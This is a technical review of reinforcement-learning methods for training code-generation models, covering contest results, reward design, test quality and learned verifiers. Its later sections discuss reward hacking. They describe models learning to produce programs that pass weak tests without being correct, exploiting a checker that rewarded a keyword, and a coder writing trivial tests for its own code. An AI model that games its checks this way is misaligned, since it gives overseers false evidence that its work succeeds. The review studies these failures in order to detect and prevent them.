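The system scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. Fifty randomly chosen submissions per problem would have averaged 156 points. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The model had therefore written programs good enough for a gold medal, but the selection procedure gained only about a quarter of the points separating random choice from the 10,000-submission score.

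OpenAI then trained o3 with more reinforcement learning and dropped the clustering. For each of the same problems, OpenAI drew 1,024 samples and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation, scoring 395.64 points in total. Before answering, o3 often wrote a slow program that tried every possibility, then compared that program's outputs on small inputs with those of its fast program. o3 thus did within one sample some of the checking that engineers had built around o1-ioi.

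The Codeforces ratings show the same progression. The original o1 was rated 1673 and o1-ioi 1807. Discarding programs that failed the public tests raised o1-ioi's rating to 2092, and the full selection procedure raised it to 2214. An early version of o3 reached 2724 without that procedure.

OpenAI concluded that large-scale reinforcement learning had made hand-built selection unnecessary. The evidence supports this for o3 on these problems, but o3 also had more training and newer data, and OpenAI did not report o3's score with o1-ioi's selection procedure. o3 also still used a very simple selection rule, which was to submit the 50 longest computations. OpenAI left the reward rule out of its description of the training, so the results provide little evidence about which reward works best.

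Both approaches remained in use. In 2025, OpenAI reached a gold-medal score with a group of general-purpose reasoning models, none trained specifically for the olympiad, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score at the International*. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, reached gold on the 2025 problems with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose parameters anyone can download. They sampled a large number of programs, clustered them by behavior and ranked them, much as o1-ioi had.

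### DeepCoder: an open recipe

Agentica and Together AI released DeepCoder-14B-Preview, a 14-billion-parameter model, along with its training recipe in 2025. Luo, Tan and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepCoder 14B Preview* that they started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which had already learned to reason by imitating R1's answers.

The team trained it on 24,000 problems for two and a half weeks with 32 H100 GPUs. Nearly all the problems came from two collections. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, counted 16,252 problems in the part from PrimeIntellect, with about 90 tests each, and used 7,436 from the part based on a collection called TACO, with about 104 tests each. The article *Open-source AI matches coding abilities of proprietary models* gives the filtering and reward rules:

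- Every problem needed an official solution that passed all its tests, and at least five tests.
- The team removed duplicates and problems that also appeared in the evaluation sets.
- During training, each program ran on the 15 most challenging tests for its problem, with strict time limits.
- The reward was 1 if the program passed all of these tests and 0 otherwise.

The team chose this rule because partial credit might teach a model to print memorized answers for public tests, or to handle simple cases without solving the problem, according to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*. Under a pass-or-fail reward, such a program gets nothing if it fails even one test, whereas partial credit would reward it for every test it passes.

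The training algorithm, GRPO+, was GRPO with changes taken partly from DAPO. The team raised the context limit to 32,000 tokens after 180 training steps, and to 64,000 for testing the finished model. The model solved 60.6 percent of LiveCodeBench problems, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini. Its Codeforces rating was 1936, compared with 1791 for its starting model, according to *Open, Compact Code Generator*. The 145-point gain is a better measure of what this training added than the comparison with o3-mini, which also reflects what the starting model had learned from R1.

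Running many tests for every sample slows training. DeepCoder's software therefore sampled programs, ran tests and updated the model in parallel, which halved the training time, according to The Decoder's *DeepCoder-14B matches OpenAI's o3-mini performance with a smaller footprint*.

### The 2026 gold-medal recipe

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) measured how much each stage of training contributed. The team collected 22,000 problems from two decades of contests and from online programming sites. Their smaller model, Nemotron-3-Nano-CC, has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. They trained it first to imitate 1.2 million worked solutions by another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and then with GRPO.

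Only 4,000 of the 22,000 problems had tests reliable enough for reinforcement learning. The researchers removed problems whose tests consistently took more than 300 seconds when run one after another, then kept 2,847 for training and 372 for choosing the best version of the model. At each step, the model wrote 16 C++ programs for each of 64 problems. A program received a reward of 1 if it earned full credit and 0 otherwise. Training used no KL penalty.

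The table shows the percentage of available points earned or problems solved with a single sample on three sets of contest problems. ICPC is the main university programming contest, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a harder benchmark related to LiveCodeBench.

| Stage | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.7 | 16.9 | 17.6 |
| After imitation | 46.7 | 47.3 | 70.7 |
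| After reinforcement learning | 48.5 | 51.0 | 71.6 |

Reinforcement learning improved all three scores, but imitation accounted for most of the progress. When Ficek and colleagues skipped imitation, 30 steps of reinforcement learning raised the IOI score only from 21.7 to 24.9 percent. They suggested that the gains from reinforcement learning were small because the model was already strong after imitation, many groups of 16 programs contained only passes or only failures, and a single reward had to cover up to 255,000 tokens of reasoning. The training was also short, and a longer run might have gained more. The best version came after 39 steps, which used 2,496 problem prompts, less than one pass through the training set.

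The next improvement came from GenCorrect, a procedure in which the model writes up to 200 programs, submits ten that differ from one another, and receives their scores on each subtask before trying again. Over five rounds, which use all 50 submissions, the IOI 2025 score rose from 360.6 to 468.2 points, above the gold threshold of 438.3. Scores on the ICPC problems stopped improving sooner. Ficek and colleagues suggested that this was because the ICPC judges only accept or reject a program, while the IOI reports a score for each subtask. Partial scores were thus useful in the prompt, even though the training reward had ignored them.

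A much larger model, Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC, attempted the IOI 2026 problems during the contest, with the same limits on time, submissions and internet access as the contestants. It scored 535.4 of 600 points, compared with 498.27 for the best human contestant and a gold threshold of 361.12. The run was unofficial and used up to 760 GPUs. In its last round, the system sampled 1,000 programs and chose ten with a ranking procedure adapted from Samadi and colleagues, so the best result again included a hand-built selection step.

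This larger model had no reinforcement learning stage specifically for code, because the researchers lacked the resources for one at that size. But they started from a version that NVIDIA had trained with verifiable rewards, and they trained it to imitate solutions from another strong reasoning model. Its score shows that a team can do without a final stage of reinforcement learning for code, though the earlier verifiable rewards may still have contributed to the model's ability.

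### Tests or text similarity for repository patches

Coding agents work on existing software projects. They search the files in a repository, edit some of them and submit a patch, a set of changes meant to fix a reported problem. The model card *DeepSWE Preview* describes an agent trained with a pass-or-fail reward based on the project's own tests. Some of these tests failed before the human developers fixed the problem, and they check whether the patch works. Others passed before the fix, and they check whether the patch has broken anything else. The reward is 1 if the patch passes every test in a selected sample of both kinds within five minutes, and 0 otherwise.

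The official evaluation for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, allows 30 minutes for a patch's tests to run. Using a limit under ten minutes speeds up training, but a correct patch then gets a reward of 0 if its tests need ten minutes.

Such rewards take far more work to compute than those for contest problems. Testing a contest program requires a compiler and some input files, while testing a patch requires a working copy of the whole project, with the right versions of all the other software it depends on. Each attempt also needs its own copy so that it cannot affect the others. If a training step included 1,024 attempts, as in NVIDIA's contest training, and each test run took the full five minutes, running them one after another would take about 85 hours, so teams have to run many environments in parallel. Long evaluation times also led DeepSeek to limit reinforcement learning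 on software engineering when training R1.

Meta's SWE-RL (2025) computes rewards without running the project. The reward is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the text of the model's patch and that of the patch the human developers accepted. A response in the wrong format gets −1. Any accepted patch is therefore usable for training, even if the project has no tests or no longer builds. Small improvements in the text also raise the reward, so the attempts in a group rarely all get the same score.

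However, similar text can behave differently. Changing one character made the odd-numbers solution add up even numbers. SWE-RL measures similarity with a standard Python function that counts the matching characters in both texts and divides by their combined length. The wrong version scores 0.98 against the right one because 61 of the 62 characters match. PPOCoder's similarity terms had the same weakness, but PPOCoder also ran tests when they were available.

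A reward based on text similarity can penalize a correct patch for differing from the developers' version. Test-based rewards avoid this problem because different solutions can pass the same tests, but they can also reward a wrong patch if no test reaches the mistake. Tests are the better measure of whether the software works, and similarity is mainly useful where running them is impossible or impractical.

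### Why partial credit can favor easy cases

The share of tests passed can differ considerably from the share of tasks solved. On HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 project-based programming tasks, OpenAI's o1 passed every test in 63.9 percent of attempts and 75.8 percent of the tests on average. A pass-or-fail reward would give no credit for the tests that failed programs did pass.

Wang and colleagues found that, with pass-or-fail rewards, typically 60 to 70 percent of the groups in their experiments gave no training signal because every program in the group received the same reward. Rewarding the share of tests passed made such groups much less common, since failed programs usually fail different numbers of tests. But it did not produce a better model on the hardest problems. On Codeforces problems from the CodeElo benchmark, pass@1 was 31.61 percent with the pass-or-fail reward and 29.41 percent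 with the share of tests passed.

Wang and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong. A problem has 100 easy tests and 10 hard ones. 95 percent of the model's programs pass any given easy test, and 20 percent pass any given hard one. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, perhaps because it tries every possibility, which works for small inputs but takes too long for large ones. Program B passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones. Neither passes every test, so a pass-or-fail reward gives both 0.

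If the reward is the share of tests passed, A gets 90/110, or 0.82, and B gets 55/110, or 0.50. Subtracting the group's average of 0.88 gives A an advantage of −0.06 and B an advantage of −0.38. Training therefore discourages B about six times as strongly as A, although only B made any progress on the hard tests.

Wang and colleagues call this "cardinality bias" and attribute it to the baseline, which many easy tests push up. That explanation is doubtful, because subtracting a baseline does not change the expected gradient. The bias is already in the reward, because training with it maximizes the sum of the pass rates over all tests, and 100 easy tests contribute ten times as many terms to that sum as 10 hard tests. Either way, if most tests check similar easy cases, those cases dominate training.

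Test suites made up mostly of easy tests are common. Wang and colleagues tested the open model Qwen3-8B on the TACO problems before training, and counted a test as easy if more than 80 percent of the model's programs passed it. For 53 percent of the problems, more than 90 percent of the tests were easy. More tests became easy during training.

### VeRPO: weighting tests by difficulty and number

VeRPO, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, gives more weight to tests that few programs pass and less weight to tests that resemble many others in difficulty. Write ρ(j) for the share of the group's programs that pass test j. The weight of the test is

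w(j) = exp(−2 ρ(j)) / N(j)

with

N(j) = Σₖ exp( −(ρ(j) − ρ(k))² / 2σ² )

The sum runs over all the problem's tests. A test with the same pass rate as test j adds 1 to N(j), and a test with a very different pass rate adds almost nothing, so N(j) is roughly the number of tests about as hard as test j. σ determines how close two pass rates have to be for the tests to count as similarly hard. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. A program's partial-credit reward is the sum of the weights of the tests it passes.

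In the example, N is 100 for an easy test and 10 for a hard one, so an easy test has a weight of exp(−1.9)/100 = 0.0015 and a hard test has a weight of exp(−0.4)/10 = 0.067. Program A scores 90 × 0.0015 = 0.13, and program B scores 50 × 0.0015 + 5 × 0.067 = 0.41. The group's average is 0.28, so A now has a negative advantage and B a positive one. If the tests had been weighted by difficulty without dividing by N, A would still have outscored B, 13.5 to 10.8.

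VeRPO adds a second term for complete success. The model may make several attempts at a problem, seeing the test results after each one. A series of T attempts gets a reward of 0.95^T if its last program passes every test, and 0 otherwise. VeRPO subtracts the group average from this reward and from the partial-credit reward separately, then adds the two differences to get the advantage of each attempt. It does not divide by the standard deviation.

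Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the 7,436 TACO problems with up to four attempts per problem. The table gives pass@1 on the CodeElo problems for several kinds of partial credit, alone or together with the reward for complete success. Standard GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward scored 31.61.

| Partial credit for each attempt | Used alone | With the reward for complete success |
|---|---|---|
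| None | – | 34.68 |
| Share of tests passed | 29.41 | 35.75 |
| Weighted by difficulty | 35.23 | 35.11 |
| Weighted by difficulty and number (VeRPO) | 37.62 | 40.44 |

Partial credit accounts for only part of VeRPO's 8.83-point gain over GRPO. With partial credit switched off, VeRPO scored 3.07 points more than GRPO, presumably because of other changes such as the lower reward for needing more attempts. Adding partial credit based on the share of tests passed raised the score by another 1.07 points, while adding VeRPO's weighted version instead raised it by 5.76. This is the best evidence here that the choice of weights matters more than whether there is partial credit.

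In the table, the difficulty-weighted reward used alone did 3.6 points better than pass-or-fail rewards on these problems. This also contradicts part of Wang and colleagues' summary, in which both simpler kinds of partial credit do worse than pass-or-fail rewards when used alone.

The comparison is reasonably fair, because the methods shared the same starting model, problems and training settings. VeRPO's extra calculation took only a tenth of a second per step. The main weakness is that the scores have no error bars from repeated training runs. The gain on CodeElo is also the largest reported. Across six benchmarks, VeRPO's average lead over GRPO was 3.12 points with several attempts and 1.26 points with a single attempt. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, the average over four benchmarks rose from 52.33 to 55.86.

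Wang and colleagues also tried using a learned reward model to produce graded scores. In training with several attempts, performance collapsed after about 190 steps, while both methods based on running tests remained stable. This supports DeepSeek's decision to avoid learned rewards for R1's reasoning problems, although one reward model's failure doesn't show that others would fail too.

VeRPO gives more weight to tests that few of the model's current programs pass, but passing one does not necessarily bring a program closer to being correct. A program might pass such a test by luck and get a large reward. The reward for complete success limits this risk, and removing that reward lowered the CodeElo score from 40.44 to 37.62.

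### CodeRL+: learning from failed programs by predicting what they do

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CodeRL+*, keep the pass-or-fail reward for writing programs and make use of the failures in another way. Despite its name, CodeRL+ does not use CodeRL's graded penalties or its critic. When a program fails, the training system gives it back to the model together with a test input and asks for the last value of each variable when the program runs. The reward for this second task is

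R = (variables predicted correctly) / (all variables)

Suppose a failed program for the odd-numbers problem uses a counter i to go through the even positions and adds every number there to a variable called total. On the list 30, 13, 24, 321, the counter ends at 2 and the total at 54. A model that predicts i = 2 and total = 0 gets a reward of 0.5. Its error seems to come from treating the program as if it skipped even numbers, when the program lacks that condition. Learning to predict 54 could help the model detect the same mistake when it writes its next program.

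Partial credit is safer here than for passing tests, because the model cannot get it by submitting an incomplete program. The method also provides a training signal even when every program in a group fails, because each failure can become a prediction problem.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 27,000 contest problems. In CodeRL+, prediction tasks made up 40 percent of each batch once enough failures had accumulated. Average pass@1 on HumanEval, LeetCode and LiveCodeBench was 57.8 percent before training, 60.9 percent with GRPO and 63.7 percent with CodeRL+. On a test of predicting what a given program returns, GRPO scored 66.0 percent and CodeRL+ 85.0 percent. The larger gain on prediction is to be expected, since CodeRL+ trains the model on a very similar task.

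Both methods trained for the same number of steps with the same batch size, so CodeRL+ used fewer samples for writing programs and still improved more. The basic comparison is therefore fair, but each benchmark score comes from one answer per problem, without error bars, and the gain on HumanEval, from 87.2 to 90.9 percent, is six problems.

The gains with other algorithms look more impressive than they are, because the baselines were weak. CodeRL+ raised the average from 54.3 to 61.7 percent when combined with PPO, and from 56.2 to 63.3 percent with another policy-gradient method, REINFORCE++. Both baselines were below the 57.8 percent the model scored before training, so training without CodeRL+ had made it worse. Jiang and colleagues used the same settings for these algorithms as for CodeRL+, and those settings may not have suited them. Similarly, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose to 42.1 percent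 with CodeRL+ but stayed at its starting score of 30.9 percent with GRPO. These experiments suggest that predicting execution can help when ordinary training goes badly, but they don't show how much it would add to a well-tuned baseline.

The method did worse when the prediction tasks included correct programs, when the researchers prepared the tasks before training, and when the model predicted only a program's output. The benefit therefore seems to depend on predicting the details of the model's own recent mistakes.

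### MURPHY: credit for a mistake that leads to a repair

Training on successive attempts at a problem also requires deciding how much credit a failed attempt deserves if a later one succeeds. RLEF had rewarded only the last program in a conversation and relied on a value network. *MURPHY* (Ekbote, Lingam and colleagues, 2025) extended GRPO to successive attempts without a value network.

The model first writes eight programs for a problem. Each one that fails a test goes back into a prompt with its error messages and failed tests, and the model writes eight repairs for it. One problem can therefore produce 8 + 64 = 72 programs. The immediate reward r of a program is the share of tests it passes, so MURPHY also uses partial credit. The method then passes rewards from the repairs back to the program they started from. The version used in the main experiments gives a failed program v the credit

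c(v) = max( r(v), highest c among its repairs )

An alternative uses the average. With two rounds, it is

c(v) = ( r(v) + γ × average c of its repairs ) / 2

where γ, at most 1, sets how much the repairs count. In both versions, programs from the last round, and those that pass every test, simply keep their own reward. GRPO then compares each program's credit with that of the others written for the same prompt.

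Suppose two of the first eight programs each pass half the tests. One program has eight repairs, of which one passes every test and seven still pass half. All the repairs of the other program pass half. The maximum gives the two programs credits of 1.0 and 0.5. The average with γ = 1 gives them 0.53 and 0.50, so the successful repair barely raises the first program's credit. In the experiments, the maximum did better with three attempts. On HumanEval, Qwen3-1.7B scored 86.6 percent with the maximum and 85.6 percent with the average, while OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 52.2 and 41.9 percent.

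A drawback of using the maximum is that a wrong program with one successful repair among eight gets the same credit of 1 as a program that is right the first time. If each repair succeeds with probability 0.3, a failed program has a 94 percent chance of getting full credit. Training then does little to favor correct first attempts. Ekbote and colleagues did not see a general decline in first-attempt success, but the gains were larger and more consistent when the model had three attempts.

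The table shows the percentage of problems solved when the model had up to three attempts and saw the visible test results between them. GRPO trained on single attempts, with eight samples per problem. GRPO-MT trained on conversations with one repair per failed program, and gave both attempts the reward of the second.

| Model and benchmark | Before training | GRPO | GRPO-MT | MURPHY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
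| Qwen3-1.7B, HumanEval | 80.1 | 83.9 | 82.1 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MBPP | 53.9 | 57.1 | 58.5 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, HumanEval | 93.5 | 94.7 | 93.8 | 95.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, MBPP | 70.9 | 72.9 | 71.4 | 73.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HumanEval | 46.0 | 48.2 | 41.9 | 52.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B, MBPP | 29.6 | 34.9 | 33.6 | 39.7 |

MURPHY had the highest score in every row, but the size of its advantage depends on the baseline. The revised version of *MURPHY* reports gains of up to 6 points over the strongest earlier methods for training on several attempts. However, the largest gain, 6.2 points for OLMo on HumanEval, is over the untrained model, because both trained baselines scored below it. The revision leaves out GRPO trained on single attempts, which the first version had included. The gains over that baseline range from 0.5 to 4.9 points.

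MURPHY wrote up to 72 programs per problem and GRPO-MT up to 144, so a larger computing budget does not explain MURPHY's improvement over GRPO-MT. GRPO had only eight samples in the table, but when Ekbote and colleagues raised this to 72 for two of the models, it still scored lower than MURPHY. The error margins cover repeated evaluations of a model, not repeated training runs, so differences of a point or less, as with Qwen3-4B, could be chance.

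Results on harder problems were mixed. In the first version, OLMo solved 6.3 percent of BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of practical programming tasks, after GRPO training but only 3.4 percent after MURPHY training. The revision replaces that benchmark with LiveCodeBench, where Qwen3-4B solved 24.3 percent of the hard problems within five attempts after MURPHY training, compared with 20.1 percent after training with the best other method and 19.2 percent before training.

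Generating 72 programs per problem takes a lot of compute, and updating the model on all of them takes still more. The *MURPHY* revision describes keeping only the groups of repairs whose rewards differ most, since similar rewards provide little training signal for GRPO. Training on about 40 programs instead of 72 cut the time per step by 21 percent and lowered the HumanEval score by 0.4 points, well within the margin of error.

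When a model makes several attempts at a problem, VeRPO bases the partial credit for each program only on the tests it passes, because Wang and colleagues considered every attempt a complete solution that needs no credit from later ones. MURPHY, by contrast, can reward a poor program for producing a useful error message. Neither team tested the other's rule, so it is unclear whether a model learns more from judging each attempt separately or from rewarding the mistakes that led to a repair.

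## 2025 and 2026: Programs that pass the tests without being right

VeRPO, CodeRL+ and MURPHY get more out of test results than a pass-or-fail reward does, but they all depend on those results being correct. Tests can pass incorrect programs or reject correct ones, and the harm these errors do to training depends less on how common they are than on whether the model can learn to cause them.

### Errors at a fixed rate

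Suppose that every wrong program passes with probability a and every correct program fails with probability b. If the model writes a correct program with probability p, its expected reward is

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p

Since a and b are constants, the gradient is (1 − a − b)∇p. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.05, it points in the same direction as with perfect tests and is 15 percent shorter. Learning slows as a + b grows and stops when the sum reaches 1. Above 1, a wrong program is more likely to pass than a correct one, and training makes the model worse.

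*Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses the factor 1 − a − b to predict whether training will improve a model, stall or degrade it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, summarizes the experiments in *Rate or Fate?* on code with artificially corrupted test results. The model scored 20.8 when trained with correct rewards. When the factor was 0.3, it scored 16.0 if most errors were rejections of correct programs and 14.6 if most were false passes.

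GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain part of that difference. If m is the measured pass rate, a + (1 − a − b)p, then with large groups GRPO multiplies ∇p by

(1 − a − b) / √(m(1 − m))

For a problem that the model solves 5 percent of the time, this weight is 4.6 with perfect tests. If the tests reject a fifth of correct programs but accept no wrong ones, the weight falls only to 4.1. If they accept a fifth of wrong programs but reject no correct ones, it falls to 1.9, because false passes make a hard problem look moderately easy. For a problem solved 95 percent of the time, the weight falls to 1.9 with the false rejections and 4.1 with the false passes, but for a weak model more problems are hard than easy.

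Models can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In one mathematics experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards for 40 percent of the questions, so that wrong answers earned 1 and correct ones 0. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on a 500-problem test, compared with 75.9 percent when all rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30 percent were reversed, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

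### False passes that a model can learn

Errors in real test suites are systematic rather than random. If no test covers a certain case, a program that fails only on that case will pass every time the model writes it. If the model writes a correct program with probability p and an incorrect program that passes with probability q, the expected reward is p + q. Its gradient is ∇p + ∇q, so training raises both probabilities.

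A toy model shows whether training favors correct programs or false passes. In it, a policy produces correct programs with probability p, false passes with probability q, and failing programs otherwise. One adjustable number for each kind sets its log-probability before normalization. The policy gradient raises the number for correct programs in proportion to p(1 − p − q) and the number for false passes in proportion to q(1 − p − q), so whichever kind is more common at the start grows faster. If p is 0.05 and q is 0.10, training shifts the balance further toward false passes. Both updates also approach zero as p + q approaches 1, so once nearly every sample passes, training does almost nothing to replace false passes with correct programs.

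*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this on simple arithmetic tasks, using checkers with planted errors. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model answered 85.6 percent of the questions correctly after training with an accurate checker. When the checker also accepted any response containing a certain word, the share of correct answers fell to 0.6 percent. With a different word, it leveled off at 64.3 percent. When including the word worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. The damage depended on how often the model already used the word and how much extra reward the word brought. The checker's overall error rate did not predict the outcome, so the factor 1 − a − b is a poor guide to errors of this kind.

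Repeated sampling magnifies false passes. If a model cannot solve a problem at all (p = 0) but writes a false pass 2 percent of the time, the measured pass@1 is 2 percent. The measured pass@100 is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.87

or about 87 percent for a problem the model never solves. Even when the model does write correct programs, running the same tests on more samples does not help anyone choose among those that pass. If p and q are both 0.02, half of the passing programs are wrong, whether the model writes a hundred or a million.

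### Training on weak and strict tests

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how false passes in a widely used test suite affect training. He or she trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP problems for 400 steps, using GRPO with a group size of eight. Five runs used MBPP's original tests, about three per problem. Five otherwise identical runs instead used about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Before starting the runs, Zhang registered the main comparison and the margin that would count as a real loss.

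Models trained on the weak tests received 8.37 points more reward during training. Zhang scored the models on unseen problems with the generated tests, and those trained on weak tests were only 0.20 points behind. The 90 percent interval ran from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 points behind. Both sets of runs improved on the starting model, so a complete failure of training does not explain the small gap.

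The generated tests also contained errors. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had passed the original tests but failed the generated ones, and confirmed that 48 percent were wrong. Most of the others had failed for reasons such as an invalid input, a faulty expected output or a time limit. Counting every failure on the generated tests as a false pass would have roughly doubled the number of false passes.

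The wrong programs that earned rewards looked like unintentional mistakes, and the model had made the same ones before reinforcement learning. Their share of the rewarded programs did not grow during training, even when Zhang extended it to 800 steps. This is reassuring only for small models and short runs, because a stronger model trained for longer has more opportunity to find and repeat errors that the tests miss.

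Zhang also showed that a check requiring little compute can identify problems with weak tests before training. The untrained model wrote 16 programs per problem, and Zhang flagged the 77 problems on which some programs passed the original tests but failed the stricter, generated ones. During training, 45.9 percent of the rewarded programs on those problems were such false passes, compared with 2.1 percent on the other 173 problems. Gupta and Joshi add that repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of all false passes.

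### CodeContests+: measuring tests on judged submissions

*CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the mutated tests in CodeContests. AlphaCode's developers had checked those tests mainly for false passes, but Wang and colleagues found that many could reject correct programs because their inputs were invalid. Only 67.1 percent of the 1.18 million generated inputs followed the rules in the problem statements. For example, a problem may specify a graph without cycles, and a correct program can crash or print nonsense if it receives a graph with one.

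In the new system, one language model reads the problem, looks for likely mistakes and special cases, and writes a program that generates inputs, including very large ones. A second model writes a program that checks whether each input obeys the problem's rules. The first model uses the error messages from this program to revise its generator until every input is valid. A known correct solution supplies the expected outputs. A third model writes the checkers that CodeContests lacked.

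Wang and colleagues measured the tests' accuracy by running 1.72 million human submissions, which contest judges had already marked, on the tests for 10,166 problems. For each problem they computed the share of correct submissions that passed (1 − b in the notation above) and the share of incorrect ones that failed (1 − a). On more than 4,000 problems, the original tests rejected at least 90 percent of the correct submissions. The factor 1 − a − b cannot exceed 0.1 for such a problem, so a model learns almost nothing from training on it. Nearly twice as many problems reached 90 percent on both measures with the new tests as with the old ones. With 25 new tests per problem, a quarter of the original number, the increase was still over 80 percent.

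The effect on training was smaller. Wang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on each dataset, using DAPO and a reward of 1 or −1. On LiveCodeBench, the new tests raised the score from 95.8 to 96.5 percent on easy problems, from 78.6 to 81.2 on medium ones and from 32.9 to 34.0 on hard ones. The scores average 15 answers per problem but come from a single comparison. The choice of problems may account for some of the gain, because the paper describes the new training set as a selection of problems with accurate tests and is inconsistent about whether the old tests were used on the same selection.

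*Klear-CodeTest* (2025) reports the same two rates. *CodeHacker* (2026) searches for inputs that break particular submissions, and *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) builds its tests from faulty programs to reduce false passes. Rates measured on human submissions may still overstate how reliable the tests are in training, because a model can make mistakes that no contestant made.

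### Training a test writer alongside the code writer

A fixed test suite does not adapt when the model starts making new mistakes. UTRL therefore trains a second model to write tests that catch the first model's errors. Lee, Hwang and Lee (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, needed only problems with a reference solution each, and no existing tests. The test writer proposes inputs with expected outputs, and a test is valid only if the reference solution passes it. Its reward is a weighted sum of two parts:

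- the share of the code writer's programs that fail at least one valid test
- the number of valid tests divided by the number written, or by a set minimum if it wrote fewer

If three of five tests are valid and four of six programs fail at least one of those three, the first part is 4/6, or 0.67. The minimum in the second part stops the test writer from getting a full score for a single trivial test. The code writer's reward is the share of valid tests that its program passes.

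Lee and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B in this way on 15,249 problems. The code writer then solved 15.3 percent of 945 unseen contest problems on its first attempt. The same model reached 15.9 percent when it trained on the dataset's own tests, and stayed below 12 percent when it trained on tests written by GPT-4o. The generated tests worked less well for choosing among finished programs. When Lee and colleagues drew 32 programs per problem from Qwen3-8B and picked the one that passed the most tests, UTRL's tests gave 14.9 percent accuracy and the dataset's own tests gave 20.3 percent. The test writer also did not improve notably after the second round of training.

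*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CURE, which trains one model to write both programs and unit tests. CURE needs trusted tests but no reference solutions, and it counts a program as correct if it passes all the trusted tests. A generated test that every correct program passes gains one point for each wrong program that fails it. A generated test that at least one correct program fails loses one point for each wrong program that passes it. For example, if 4 of 16 programs are correct, a test that those four pass and nine of the others fail scores 9. A test that all 16 pass scores 0, and a test that one correct program fails and five wrong programs pass scores −5.

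This reward comes from a condition for generated tests to be useful as a group. Let u be the probability that a generated test is correct, v the probability that a wrong program passes a correct test, and w the probability that a wrong program passes an incorrect test. Wang and colleagues assume that a correct program passes every correct test and no incorrect ones, so it passes a share u of all tests. A wrong program passes a share uv + (1 − u)w. Counting passes favors the correct program only if the difference is positive:

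u(1 − v) − (1 − u)w > 0

A shared error raises the last term. Suppose u = 0.4 and v = 0.4. If wrong programs seldom pass wrong tests, say with w = 0.1, a correct program passes 40 percent of the tests and a wrong one passes 22 percent. But if the model makes the same mistake about the problem in both its programs and its tests, w might be 0.9. The wrong program then passes 70 percent of the tests, so writing more tests makes it more certain that the wrong program will be chosen.

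Both systems prevent such an agreement by using something that neither the code writer nor the test writer produces. In UTRL, a test based on the shared misreading disagrees with the reference solution, so UTRL doesn't count it. CURE penalizes such a test for rejecting any correct program in the batch, and bases the code writer's reward only on the trusted tests. But CURE's penalty requires at least one correct program among the samples, which is hard to guarantee on difficult problems. UTRL requires a correct reference solution and problems where each input has only one correct output, since otherwise the test writer can earn rewards for rejecting good programs. The survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out that training without reference code, as CURE does, is not the same as training without reference supervision.

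For two Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, CURE raised the accuracy of generated tests by an average of 37.8 points and first-attempt success by an average of 5.3 points. Wang and colleagues also trained another model using tests from a finished 4-billion-parameter CURE model as the only reward. After 150 steps, the gains were comparable to those from trusted tests. However, the CURE model had itself learned from trusted tests, so the new model's training still depended on them indirectly.

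CURE's test writer is given only the problem statement, which limits the bugs its tests can catch. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation*, describe a problem that asks how strong street lamps must be to light a whole street. One program checked the gaps between lamps and the gap at the far end but left out the gap at the start. With lamps at positions 8 and 9 on a street of length 10, it printed 1 instead of 8. Someone who reads the program can see the omission, but a test written without reading it is unlikely to put every lamp at one end.

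Letting the test writer read the program creates a new risk when one model plays both roles. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Code-A1* that the model can write trivial tests for its own code, because the easy reward for passing offsets the penalty for weak testing. Their system uses two separate models with opposite goals and rewards the test writer when the code fails. It also checks every test against a reference solution and corrects the expected output if it is wrong. Without that check, the test writer could make the code fail by specifying impossible outputs. The resulting code writers matched or exceeded models trained on human-written tests.

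### Learned verifiers

Another option is to train a model to judge programs without running them. Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, trained such verifiers to pick the one correct program from a list of two to five. They used GRPO, with a reward of 1 for the right choice, on CodeContests+ problems whose tests accepted more than 90 percent of correct programs and rejected more than 90 percent of incorrect ones.

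| Comparison | 1.5 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 49.6 | 88.0 |
| Programs by stronger models | 46.1 | 83.7 |
| Wrong programs that pass 70 to 90 percent of the tests | 40.7 | 66.8 |
| Programs altered to mislead the verifier | 41.0 | 83.7 |

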